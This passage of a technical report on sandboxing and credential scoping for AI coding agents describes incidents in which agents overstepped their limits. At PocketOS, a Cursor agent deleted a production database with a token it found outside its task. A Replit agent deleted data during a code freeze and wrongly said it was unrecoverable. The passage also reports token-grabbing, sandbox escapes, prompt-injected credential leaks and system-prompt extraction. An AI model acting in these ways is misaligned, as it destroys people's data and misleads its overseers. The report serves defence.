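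Memory is a larger constraint. By default, E2B and Microsandbox let each microVM use up to about half a gigabyte, and Arrakis let each use up to about 19 gigabytes. Even at the smaller limit, 50 microVMs could use 25 gigabytes. The host also has little information about which memory a guest still needs. *ParaCell* (2026) addresses this by having the guest kernel send the host information about its planned memory use, and reports promising results for agent workloads.

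The effect on running speed depends on the workload and on the other programs sharing the host. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) describes a memory test in which one program ran for 80 minutes while up to seven others started beside it. gVisor was slower from the beginning because it translates memory addresses twice, and it slowed further as the other programs competed for the same kernel locks. Firecracker was slower just after startup, while it was obtaining its memory from the host, but after that the other programs had no effect on it. A busy build server may therefore get steadier performance from microVMs such as Firecracker, even though they take longer to reach full speed.

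gVisor has the most difficulty with compatibility. The Sentry does not implement every Linux system call, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that it rejects calls for fast disk and network access, certain memory-handling functions and disk quotas. Some programs have a slower alternative and continue, while others fail. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) concludes that gVisor supports fewer programs than Docker, and that Kata Containers start more slowly and use more resources. A microVM runs a real Linux kernel, so most Linux programs work unchanged, but the host has to support hardware virtualisation, which some rented cloud machines do not offer.

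An agent may also need to try several repairs from the same starting point, which requires copies of a running environment, a use these systems were not designed for. Copying a whole virtual machine through the disk is slow. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) extends gVisor to copy a container's files, memory and running programs together, without hardware virtualisation. The copies share memory until one of them changes it.

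### Sandlock and SideKernel

Two tools from 2026 give opposite answers to the question of how much isolation a developer's own computer needs.

Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock for agents that run dozens of short commands a minute on machines where the developer often has no administrator rights. It confines each command with Landlock and seccomp. The kernel enforces fixed rules, such as which folders a command can write to, and a supervisor outside the sandbox handles decisions that depend on what the command does, such as which address it contacts. Sandlock can also hold back a command's file changes until the developer accepts them. A task can run in stages with different permissions. For example, the stage that reads a customer's bug report might have no network access.

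Wang and Zheng assume that a command may be hostile but that the host kernel is sound. They explicitly exclude kernel flaws, so Sandlock gives no guarantee against one like Copy Fail.

In return, Sandlock is very fast. On an ordinary Linux workstation, it added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock from start to finish. The Redis database ran as fast in Sandlock as without a sandbox, while in Docker it reached about 76% of that speed. Checking individual network messages raised a typical round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a language model call takes.

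At 30 commands a minute, using a new Docker container for each command would add about eight seconds of overhead every minute, compared with less than 0.2 seconds with Sandlock. Keeping one container open for the whole task would remove most of that difference, but all the commands would then share its files and permissions.

Sandlock's rules worked as intended in all ten checks by its developers, Wang and Zheng, and common tools such as Python, Node and pytest ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders. Ten checks by the developers themselves provide little evidence of how well Sandlock would resist a determined attacker. It also needs a recent Linux kernel (6.12 or later), and its memory limits are meant more for accidents than for attacks. Wang and Zheng write that "a microVM remains the right answer" for hostile code from several customers.

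*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) treats the agent as the adversary, whether a prompt injection or its own mistake made it dangerous. It runs Claude Code in a microVM on a Mac, using Apple's virtualisation software and a small Linux kernel from the Kata project. Even with full control inside the microVM, the agent would have to break the virtualisation software to reach the Mac's kernel.

Prasakis tested SideKernel for convenience, not startup time or speed. It passed 19 of 23 checks for features such as sharing files and keeping installed packages, the same number as Docker Sandboxes, a commercial product. Prasakis designed and ran the checks alone, and SideKernel has not had a formal security review. The microVM runs Linux, so the agent cannot test native Mac applications in it.

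SideKernel gives up some protection for convenience. It makes network services that the agent starts available on the Mac. It also automatically shares the developer's current folder with the agent, which can change or delete anything in it. An agent that misunderstands a request could erase the project without breaking out of the microVM. Sandlock has a weaker boundary, but it would protect the project better in that case because it holds back file changes.

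### Few developers use any sandbox

Prasakis also surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of those 68, 38.2% were using a sandbox, 10.3% had stopped and 51.5% had never used one. The respondents came from Prasakis's professional contacts, a start-up community and Georgia Tech's online forums, and a third of the agent users worked in security. Prasakis therefore expects the real share of sandbox users to be lower. Even for a random sample of this size, the margin of error would put the share anywhere from about 27% to 50%.

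The question may also have missed some sandbox use. Of the 35 people who said they had never used a sandbox, seven said one reason was that their agent's built-in sandboxing was sufficient. If they had it switched on, they were using process restrictions but did not count them as a sandbox.

Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 said they had never considered it, which was the most common reason. Eleven knew of no good options, and nine thought the benefit was not worth the effort. Among the 33 current and former users, eight had trouble setting up their tools again, eight had trouble with networking and seven had trouble sharing files. Only four complained that the sandbox was slow. For these respondents at least, having a sandbox already set up and turned on by default would matter more than having one that starts 100 milliseconds faster.

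### Which boundary fits which case

For one developer working on their own code, process restrictions or a well-configured container are usually enough. The most likely problem is an agent that deletes the wrong file or reads a credential it doesn't need, and limits on file and network access address that directly. A kernel flaw would expose only the developer's own machine. That is still serious if the machine holds production credentials, and a microVM is then worth the extra memory.

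Unknown packages, such as those the invoice task installs, should run on their own kernel, or at least in gVisor. The company may already have this separation if it has switched to single-use runners and each one is a new virtual machine. A container inside such a machine shares its kernel only with other steps of the same job, so the company mainly has to keep the deployment credential off the machine. On a persistent runner that handles several repositories, the company should start a microVM for each task, or use gVisor if the tests run correctly in it.

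In *Layered sandboxing for AI agents*, Geiger (2026) argues that no single sandbox technology covers everything a coding agent can do. An agent in a microVM with open internet access, for example, can still send the invoice service's source code anywhere. Geiger, who writes for the software company Red Hat, combines the company's sandboxed containers with Nvidia's OpenShell, which checks an agent's outgoing requests.

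Ordinary containers don't isolate customers well enough when several share a host, because each customer can supply hostile code and one kernel flaw would expose all of them. A microVM for each task is the safer default, though Google recommends gVisor for isolating workloads and gVisor has a good record on escapes. Andronchik and Lokhmakov's figures can't be used to choose between microVMs and gVisor here, because their study covers a company running untrusted code on its own machines and excludes attacks between customers. The provider also has to keep the host kernel, guest kernels and isolation software up to date, and be able to move tasks off a host within a day or two when a flaw like Copy Fail appears.

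## What makes a sandbox separate for each task?

A microVM protects the host, but if the example company runs all 40 daily tasks in the same microVM, each task can read and change whatever earlier tasks left behind. To separate the tasks, the company has to create a new environment for each one, put in only what that task needs, and delete the environment when the task ends.

### From image to deletion

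For the invoice bug, the sandbox would go through eight steps.

| Step | What happens | Leak it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Start from a pinned image | The sandbox starts from one exact version of a prepared file system | Altered tools and files from earlier tasks |
| Fetch one repository | The sandbox receives the invoice service's code at a chosen version | Exposure of the other 11 services' code |
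| Install dependencies | A setup script installs the exact package versions the project lists | Unreviewed package versions entering the task |
| Remove setup secrets | The sandbox deletes the package registry's password | The agent or its tests reading the password |
| Close the network | Outside connections stop working | Code and data leaving, and new code arriving |
| Let the agent work | The agent edits and tests inside fixed limits | Changes to the host or to other tasks |
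| Export the result | Only the changed lines of code leave | Stray data and altered tools leaving with the fix |
| Destroy the rest | The host deletes the files and stops all programs | Anything passing to the next task |

Installation needs network access and often a password, so both have to stay until it finishes and then be removed before the agent reads the customers' text in the bug report. If only the password were removed, the agent could still send out the invoice service's source code. If only network access were removed, the agent could still read the password, which could get out in the exported result, for instance in a test file.

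Pinning an image keeps its contents the same, including any vulnerabilities, so the company still has to rebuild the image regularly to receive security fixes.

Some tasks need a second repository. The invoice service might use a library that several services share, and the agent would have to read the library's code. Docker's *Sandbox environment files* shows how to add the second repository as read-only, next to the one the agent may change.

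For the last step, Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows* (2026), a guide for developers at the university, recommends destroying the environment after each task or wiping it on a schedule. A schedule is easier to run, but all the tasks between two wipes share an environment.

### Codex cloud's two phases

OpenAI's Codex follows most of these steps when it runs a task on OpenAI's servers. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Codex first creates a container with the chosen version of the repository. The container starts from a standard image with common programming languages and tools, and the customer can set the language versions.

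In the setup phase, Codex runs the customer's setup script with internet access and any secrets the customer has stored. It then removes the secrets and starts the agent, by default without internet access. The agent edits code and runs tests until it finishes, then presents an answer and a diff (a list of the lines it changed). The developer can turn the diff into a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the project.

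Codex has separate settings for secrets and environment variables, which are easy to confuse because the customer enters both in advance. The agent can read an environment variable for the whole task, including a cloud key saved as one. Codex adds an extra layer of encryption to secrets and makes them available only to the setup script. For the invoice service, the name of the test database could be an environment variable, but the password for a private package registry should be a secret.

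Removing a secret from the environment variables does not delete copies on the disk, as in Google's issue-sorting workflow. If the setup script writes the registry password into a settings file, the script must also delete that file.

Package installation scripts run during setup, while both the network and the secrets are available, so a malicious package could send a secret out before the agent starts. Separating the two phases therefore protects setup secrets from the agent but not from the project's dependencies. The company can limit the damage by fixing the package versions and using a registry password that only permits downloads.

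Secrets that disappear after setup are inconvenient for programs that need a key while they run. In *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a discussion on OpenAI's community forum, a developer describes a Python program that calls several language models and needs their API keys for as long as the container exists. The developer could save the keys as environment variables and open the network, but then the agent could read the keys and send them elsewhere. For most tests, a stand-in that returns prepared answers is safer, although it won't reveal problems with the real service. If the program needs the real service, a credential broker outside the sandbox can add the key to its requests.

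Claude Code's cloud version gives each session a new virtual machine but has no separate store for secrets, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*. Any command, and anyone who uses the same environment, can read the environment variables, so Anthropic advises customers not to put credentials there. By default, the agent can also reach an allowlist of outside addresses, including package registries. Anthropic restricts code export more tightly, using a service outside the virtual machine that holds the real GitHub token and lets the agent upload code only to the session's own working branch.

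### Claude Code on a developer's machine

A developer's laptop already holds their files and credentials when a task starts, so the sandbox has to block access to whatever the task doesn't need. Claude Code's built-in sandbox is off by default. Once the developer turns it on, the operating system limits the shell commands that Claude runs.

Besides the project folder, Anthropic lets these commands write to a temporary folder and any other folders the developer adds. The commands can also read almost the whole disk. The sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to block, so the developer has to name each file and environment variable to protect.

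The limits also apply to child processes, the programs that a command starts. If Claude runs the invoice tests and a test launches a package's script, the script has the same limits as the original command. The sandbox can therefore restrict a dangerous program even when a harmless-looking command starts it.

Even in the project folder, the sandbox blocks changes to Claude Code's settings, shell startup files, editor settings and Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. Without this rule, a command could add code to one of these files, and a program outside the sandbox could run it later.

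A command can still run outside the sandbox. When a command fails inside it, Claude may ask to run the command again outside the sandbox. If the developer has set a rule that allows the command, the second attempt runs without a prompt. If the sandbox cannot start at all, such as when a required program is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. The company can disable both behaviours in its central settings, and should do so if it relies on the sandbox.

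The larger gap is that the sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. Connected tool servers, which give the agent extra functions such as searching a customer database, run with the developer's full access when they are on the laptop. So do hooks, the commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments. If the company blocks a cloud key file in the sandbox settings, shell commands can't open it, but the built-in reading tool can unless a permission rule also forbids it.

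Anthropic therefore considers the shell sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work. It recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which applies the same kind of limits to an entire program. The built-in tools, tool servers and hooks then run inside the same boundary.

A boundary around the whole process still has to leave some files writable, because Claude Code needs to save its settings. A session could add a hook to those settings that runs without limits the next time the developer starts Claude Code normally. Anthropic advises blocking changes to the settings that can load code, and checking all writable folders after an unattended run. On Linux, the runtime lists the files to protect only once, at launch, so the list does not cover a repository that the agent creates during the session.

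Even with all of this, a laptop sandbox keeps the same project folder and settings from one task to the next, so it isn't separate for each task. Copying the repository into a new container for every task would give the company that separation.

### Isolating one tool or the whole agent

Some systems put a boundary around each tool instead of around the agent. Pirch and colleagues compared two general-purpose agents, one of each kind. IronClaw runs individual tools in WebAssembly, a format for executing code with narrowly defined access, and limits them to a work folder and an allowlist of web addresses. NemoClaw puts the entire agent in a sandbox.

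Isolating each tool separately allows finer limits, since a tool that formats invoices can have no network access while another downloads exchange rates. But each tool needs its own boundary, and one unrestricted tool can defeat the limits on the others. IronClaw's limits, for example, don't cover tools it reaches through a separate tool server. This approach works poorly for a coding agent with a shell because the shell can start almost any program. A boundary around the whole agent covers all its tools, but everything inside shares the same access.

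Pirch and colleagues tried five attacks on each agent's sandboxing. One succeeded against IronClaw, by changing its configuration, and one against NemoClaw, by extracting its system prompt (the instructions its operator gives the model). In this small test, neither approach was clearly better at protecting the host.

Neither kept users apart, however. In all four agents in the study, one user could get data from another user's session because a single running agent served both. NemoClaw's sandbox surrounded the agent and both sessions. A boundary around the whole agent therefore separates tasks only if each task gets its own copy of the agent. The four were not coding agents, and an attack counted as successful if it worked once in up to three attempts, so the results show that such leaks are possible but not how often they would occur.

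Anthropic has used both approaches in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. At first the whole agent ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer, so the user had no agent if the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the program that runs the model outside and left only code execution in the virtual machine. It considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network that the agent's code can use. It also moved local tool servers outside, where they are easier to inspect but run like any other software the user has installed.

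Strong isolation also makes it harder for companies to monitor their computers for attacks. Their security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. A company that destroys each sandbox has to copy the logs out first, or it may have nothing to investigate when something goes wrong.

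### What the approval figures measure

Before Claude Code had a sandbox, it asked the user for permission before changing a file, running most commands or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts, and says that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them, which it calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced the sandbox, reports that sandboxing reduced prompts by 84% in internal use.

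Neither figure measures safety. Suppose the company's agents produce 1,000 prompts a day, five of them for dangerous actions. At an approval rate of 93%, users refuse 70 prompts, which might include all five dangerous ones or none. Attentive users would also approve most requests if nearly all of them were harmless. The study in which people stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands is much stronger evidence that approval prompts offer little protection.

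The 84% figure shows that developers were interrupted far less often. Removing all prompts and limits would reduce interruptions by 100%, so the number alone can't show that the sandbox prevented harm. To show that, Anthropic would need to report how many harmful actions the sandbox blocked, or how often damage occurred with and without it. The figure also comes from Anthropic's own use, and other companies' tools and projects may need more exceptions.

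The sandbox would also reduce the company's 1,000 daily prompts to 160. Many routine edits and tests would no longer need approval, so requests to contact a new address or run a command without limits would probably make up a larger share of the remaining prompts. A user who approves those out of habit could do more damage with each click than before. Fewer prompts should make it easier to read each one, but Anthropic has not published the approval rate for the prompts that remain.

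People supervise agents by interrupting them as well as by approving their actions. Experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic expects this kind of supervision to become harder as agents write more complicated commands and developers run several agents at once.

### What still connects separate tasks

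Even when each task has its own container, the containers may start from the same saved state. Codex caches a container's state after running the setup script and reuses it for up to 12 hours. On OpenAI's Business and Enterprise plans, everyone with access to an environment shares this cache.

If the setup script installs a malicious package, colleagues' tasks may start with that package for the next twelve hours. Destroying one task's container doesn't help, because the package is in the saved copy. A password the setup script left on disk would also reach every colleague's agent.

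Codex prepares the saved container from the repository's main branch before the agent starts, so an agent misled by a bug report should be unable to alter what later tasks receive. Cline's build cache lacked this protection, because a job that read strangers' text could write files that a release job later used.

Codex discards the cache automatically when someone changes the setup script, the maintenance script that updates reused containers, the environment variables or the secrets. If a package turns out to be malicious, someone has to reset the cache by hand. Claude Code's cloud version reuses its saved state for about seven days, 14 times as long as Codex's maximum, unless the customer changes the setup script or the permitted addresses.

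Rebuilding everything for each task would avoid the problem but take time. Anthropic asks customers to keep setup scripts under about five minutes. At five minutes each, 40 setups a day would take 3 hours and 20 minutes of machine time. The company could instead build one image each morning from reviewed code and let tasks copy it but not change it. No task could then add a bad package to the image, though one included in the morning build could still reach every task that day.

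The repository also connects tasks, because each task starts from code that earlier tasks helped write and may read agent instructions stored there. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists pull requests, change history and agent instruction files among the places prompt injections can hide. If a misled agent adds a sentence to an instruction file and a developer merges it, every later agent reads that sentence as part of its instructions. Anthropic warns that the same can happen through an agent's saved memory.

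Two sandboxed tasks can also affect each other through a shared service. If they use the same test database, one can read or alter the other's records. Starting a separate database with invented data inside each sandbox avoids this, and Claude Code's cloud machines come with PostgreSQL and Redis for this purpose.

Shared services can carry prompts as well as data. After the exercise in which a prompt led Claude to send out cloud credentials, Anthropic's staff discussed the prompt in the company's internal chat. When someone pointed out that some internal agents read that chat, the staff added a marker to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

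### Treating the output as untrusted

The exported change leaves the sandbox by design. Pillar Security found in 2026 that trusted programs outside a sandbox may later run files that an agent wrote inside it, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. The company should therefore treat everything an agent exports as untrusted.

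The company can start by exporting a diff instead of the whole project folder. A program outside the sandbox should produce the diff by comparing the agent's files with the original version, since the agent could have altered the comparison tool inside. The company should discard compiled programs and rebuild them from the reviewed source code.

The list of changed files also helps show whether the agent went beyond its task. A correction to invoice totals should affect the invoice code and its tests. If the diff also changes build instructions, the package list, editor settings or an agent's instruction file, a person should approve those changes separately, because other programs may act on them automatically. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's sandbox on a developer's own machine blocks some of these changes by keeping the Git folder and Codex's configuration folders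 read-only, even inside a project that the agent may otherwise edit.

Developers also have to be careful where they open the result. Claude Code had three flaws, reported between mid-2025 and January 2026, that let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before it reads or runs the project's settings. Developers can avoid relying on every editor and extension to do the same by reading the diff on the code-hosting site or opening the project in another sandbox.

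OpenAI recommends treating Codex's suggestions like any other pull request, with tests and a review of the diff. The company should run those tests on the build machine that has no cloud role. Spending ten minutes reviewing each of the 40 daily changes would take 6 hours and 40 minutes a day, and reviewers would probably start approving changes out of habit. An automatic check of which files changed can help them spend most of their time on the changes that affect builds, settings or permissions.

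## How much can one credential destroy?

Reviewing an agent's changes does not help when the agent uses a credential to act on production directly. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for rental businesses, mainly car rental firms. The agent sent a single request to Railway, which hosted the database. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, an account that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published the next day.

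### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) on Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a token for this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes.

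Railway's API immediately deleted the volume that held the production data, along with the volume's backups. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect vehicles from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild their reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

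When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it said it had guessed that only staging would be affected and had not checked. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model generates such explanations afterwards and they may be plausible but wrong. Neither Crane nor Railway has explained how a staging task led the agent to a production volume.

Crane places the deletion on Friday afternoon, and the AI Incident Database gives the same date, April 24. The ABC News article *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) treats Saturday as the day of the incident, but Crane published the post that day.

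Railway recovered the data that Sunday. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once the company was in contact with Crane. Railway's own statement, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that PocketOS got all its data back. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still lists significant data loss, which was the situation before the recovery.

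Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab does not specify in the statement which copy Railway used.

Railway then changed its API so that deleted volumes can be recovered for 48 hours, according to its *Changelog #0288* (May 1, 2026). Volumes deleted through the website had already had this protection since August 2025. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make it clearer how much access each type of token gives.

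### Which single fix would have been enough?

Crane blames Cursor's safeguards and Railway's tokens, backups and API. To compare these explanations, it helps to consider fixing one problem at a time while leaving everything else unchanged.

| Only this is different | Does the agent delete the volume? | Does PocketOS lose data? |
|---|---|---|
| The model asks before deleting | No | No |
| The token permits only domain changes | No, unless the agent finds another token | No |
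| PocketOS has a recent backup elsewhere | Yes | Only what changed since that backup |
| The API delays deletion by 48 hours | Yes, but reversibly | No, if someone notices in time |

Both Cursor and PocketOS's project rules instructed the model not to take destructive actions, but the rule that the agent quoted afterwards was about Git commands, so the model had to generalize it to disks. When Anthropic released the model, Claude Opus 4.6, it reported that the model sometimes took risky actions without asking permission. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic's finding of "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal use.

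Newer models fail less often. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8% for Claude Mythos Preview in a test of destructive actions on production systems. If four of the invented company's 40 daily tasks resembled those in the test, a 0.8% failure rate would still mean about one destructive action a month.

Crane writes that every Railway token was effectively an administrator's token. Abdelwahab replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed and that PocketOS had used the broadest kind, which covers a whole account. Railway's *Public API* supports Abdelwahab on the existence of narrower tokens, listing some for one workspace and others for one environment in a project. But none of these tokens limits its holder to particular actions.

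A narrower Railway token might not have saved the database. PocketOS probably needed custom domains on its production services, so a suitable token would have had to cover production. In the Railway forum post *Project Token Can’t Rename Volumes*, 0xsikipon reports that even a token for a single environment can delete volumes there, although it cannot rename them. A staging token would have stopped the agent, but it could not have been used to manage production domains.

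PocketOS needed a token limited by action as well as by environment. Some other hosting companies offer this. Akamai's *Delete a volume* requires a specific permission for volumes, which a token for managing domains would not need. Northflank's *Delete volume backup* requires a separate permission to delete backups. Railway offers finer permissions through OAuth, which lets a user approve what an outside application may do, but it designed that option for third-party applications.

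With a recent backup stored elsewhere, Crane could have restored the data without Railway's help, though the outage would still have happened. Railway needed only half an hour to restore the data, so most of the delay came before the restore began. Railway had warned before the incident that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. A customer had also asked for protection against this in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*.

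If deletion had been delayed, production would still have gone offline, but Crane could have restored the volume as soon as the problem appeared. Either a delay or a token limited to domain changes would have worked regardless of why the agent sent the request.

### Replit's shared database

In an earlier case, from July 2025, an agent deleted a production database without needing a stray token. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with the agent of Replit, a service for writing and hosting software. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and, according to SaaStr, had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

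At the time, Replit used one database for previews, testing and production, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported. The agent's ordinary development access therefore included live data. The agent told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but Fortune reported that he recovered it manually.

In a July 20 post quoted by SFist (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had begun separating development and production databases. Replit now gives each published application its own production database. The agent can read a copy of this database but cannot modify the original. The agent's changes to the structure of the development database can still reach production when the developer publishes an update, but Replit flags any that could remove data and waits for the developer's approval.

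PocketOS had separate staging and production environments, but one token worked in both. Separating environments limits an agent only if each has its own credentials.

### Calculating the blast radius

A credential's blast radius is the full list of resources its holder can reach, directly or through other identities, with the permitted actions on each. You can find it by drawing arrows from the credential to every resource it can act on, labeled with the permitted actions, and to every identity it can assume, such as another service account. A stored password or token that the holder can read also counts as an identity. You then do the same for each new identity until there are no new arrows to draw.

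This can also be written as a formula:

B(c) = the union of P(i) for every identity i in R(c)

Here c is the credential, R(c) contains c and every identity reachable from it, and P(i) is the set of resource-action pairs that identity i permits directly.

For the agent fixing the invoice bug, the arrows might look like this:

| Identity | What it permits directly | Identity it leads to |
|---|---|---|
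| Agent's repository token | Change code for 12 services, start a build | Build runner |
| Build runner | Read build files, upload images | Deployment credential |
| Deployment credential | Update 24 deployment targets | None |

An attacker who holds the repository token can therefore affect all 24 targets, although the token permits no deployments directly. The attack on Google's issue-sorting workflow moved from one service account to another in a similar way.

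An agent's blast radius is the combined blast radius of every credential it can reach, including those nobody meant to give it. At PocketOS, the agent could therefore affect everything in the Railway account during a task that should have been limited to staging. Railway's account tokens cover every workspace the user belongs to, so a freelancer's forgotten token could expose several clients at once.

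The calculation gives an upper limit rather than a forecast, because an arrow means only that an action is possible, even if it would take several unlikely steps. Omitting an arrow is a more serious error than including an unlikely one, because the company would then believe a resource was safe when it was not.

### Measuring exposure over time

A list of resources does not show how long a credential can act on them. One simple measure is target-hours, the number of deployment targets a credential covers multiplied by the hours for which it is valid. The invented company's standing deployment credential covers 24 targets all day:

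24 targets × 24 hours = 576 target-hours a day

Suppose each of the 40 daily tasks instead gets its own credential for one target, valid for 15 minutes:

40 credentials × 1 target × 0.25 hours = 10 target-hours a day

The reduction is just over 98%, and it depends on limiting both scope and time. If the 40 credentials lasted 15 minutes but each covered all 24 targets, the total would be 240. A standing credential limited to the 12 staging targets would bring it to 288.

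Target-hours are most useful for judging the risk from a stolen credential, since a thief can't use an expired one. They are much less useful for judging the risk from the agent's own mistakes, because its credential is valid while it works. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, one hundredth of the credential's fifteen-minute life. Shortening that life to five minutes would cut the total to about three target-hours without making such a deletion any less likely.

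The measure also leaves out severity. An hour of access to a staging copy counts the same as an hour of access to customers' payment records, and permission to read a log counts the same as permission to delete a database. Suppose rebuilding a staging copy takes two hours of work and recovering from the loss of a production service takes 200. Someone who used the standing credential to destroy everything could then cause 2,424 hours of recovery work, while a credential that covers one staging copy could cause two. That ratio is about 1,200 to 1, compared with about 58 to 1 in target-hours.

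Even this estimate leaves out stolen data, which repair work cannot make private again. The company should therefore record target-hours alongside a separate list of the irreversible actions each credential permits. A credential that can delete production data belongs at the top of that list even if it is valid for only a minute.

### Backups outside the credential's reach

A backup protects against a misused credential only if neither that credential nor any identity reachable through it can delete the backup. Copies on the same volume as the original data do not meet this condition, and neither do copies on another disk that the same token can delete.

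Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes several kinds of backup. Volume snapshots are useful after a bad update, but they disappear if someone wipes the volume. Point-in-time recovery keeps a continuous record of changes and can restore the database to any moment in roughly the past four weeks. For a deleted volume or project, the guide relies on exported copies stored elsewhere.

The guide suggests keeping those copies in a separate storage area on Railway or with another provider. Another provider is safer if an agent obtains an account token, which covers all of a customer's resources on Railway. The program that uploads the copies should have permission to add files but not to delete or overwrite them. Otherwise an agent that finds the upload credential could destroy the backups too. Some storage services can also block deletion. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes vaults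 that can do this and that store copies independently of the original volume.

A second provider also protects against mistakes by the first. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of a $124 billion fund. The fund's copies in more than one region did not protect it from the deletion, and it relied on a backup with another company. In May 2026, Google Cloud blocked Railway's own account, which took Railway offline.

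Storing backups is cheap. If each of the invented company's 12 services has 20 gigabytes of data and the company keeps 14 daily copies, it needs 3,360 gigabytes. At Railway's price of $0.015 per gigabyte a month, that costs about $50 a month, before any charges for moving the data. Restoring from a daily copy can still lose up to 24 hours of data, so a busy payment service may need more frequent backups.

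The company also has to check that its provider's backups cover the kind of deletion it is worried about. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer described losing production data in May 2026 to a command run inside the database. The customer had read about PocketOS and asked for the same recovery. According to the accepted forum answer, Railway's safeguards covered volume deletion but not commands run inside a working database. Someone with a database password can therefore destroy data that the hosting provider has no copy of.

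Railway's guide advises customers to practise restoring a backup and to record how long it takes and how old the backup is. Customers can use those figures to work out how long an outage would last and how much recent work they would lose. The test should use a separate database, and the agent should not have the credentials for restoring production.

### Finding credentials nobody meant to give

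Crane knew that the token existed but not what it could do. To find such credentials before an agent does, the company should search using the agent's account and environment. A search of the project folder alone would miss tokens elsewhere on the disk, in the command history or in old versions of the code.

Command-line tool logins are harder to find this way because they may be stored in the system keychain instead of a readable file. An agent that can run a logged-in tool can use the developer's login without seeing the secret. The company can check which account each tool is using, then log the tool out or give the agent an environment where no tool is logged in.

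Copied settings can also carry access from one project to another. Under Replit's older system, copying an application also copied its database credential, so both applications used the same database. Replit shut down these shared databases in June 2026. The invented company should check for the same problem in any service that a developer created by copying an old one.

The company then has to check what each credential it finds can do, because a label such as "domains" may describe only what someone intended the credential to do. Railway's documentation includes a harmless request that returns the user's name and email address. The request works with an account token but not with a workspace or project token, so it is a quick way to identify account tokens, the broadest kind. To check for a dangerous permission such as deleting volumes, the company can create an empty volume in a test project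 and try to delete it with the token. It should never run this test on a volume that holds data.

The provider's activity log can show which permissions go unused. If a token can delete volumes but has only been used to change domains for three months, the company should replace it with a narrower one. If the provider offers nothing narrower, the company should move the domain work to a service outside the agent's reach. Some rarely used permissions are still needed, such as those for restoring a database after a failure. The company can keep these in a separate emergency account that agents cannot use.

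Backups need a separate check. For each production database, the company can list every identity that can delete the data and every identity that can delete its backups, including identities reachable through other accounts. Any identity on both lists can delete both the data and the backups needed to restore it. Checking all 12 services would take six hours at half an hour each, and the company would have to repeat the work as developers add tokens and change roles.

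## How can a credential be limited to one task?

The invented company can replace its standing deployment credential, which covers all 24 targets, with a separate credential for each deployment. It first has to write down what a deployment needs. The cloud then needs a way to recognise the job requesting the credential.

### The scope of a staging deployment

A credential's scope has four dimensions: the actions it permits, the resources it permits them on, the environment those resources belong to, and the time for which it is valid. For the invoice fix, a suitable credential would look like this:

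| Dimension | Included | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Replace the running image, check whether the deployment worked | Delete the service, read its secrets, change permissions |
| Resource | The invoice service | The other 11 services, all databases |
| Environment | Staging | Production |
| Time | 15 minutes from the start of the deployment | The hours the agent spends on the code |

Cloud providers don't always treat these dimensions separately. A permission policy on Amazon Web Services (AWS) has fields for actions, resources and conditions, but none for the environment. The company could use resource names to tell staging from production, but a name pattern that is slightly too broad would match both. Separate cloud accounts are safer because, as AWS explains, a policy in one account does not by itself give access to resources in another.

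Anyone who can replace the invoice service's image in staging can run any program there with the service's permissions. If the staging service can read the production database, that program can too, so the company also has to narrow the service's own permissions.

### How a job proves its identity

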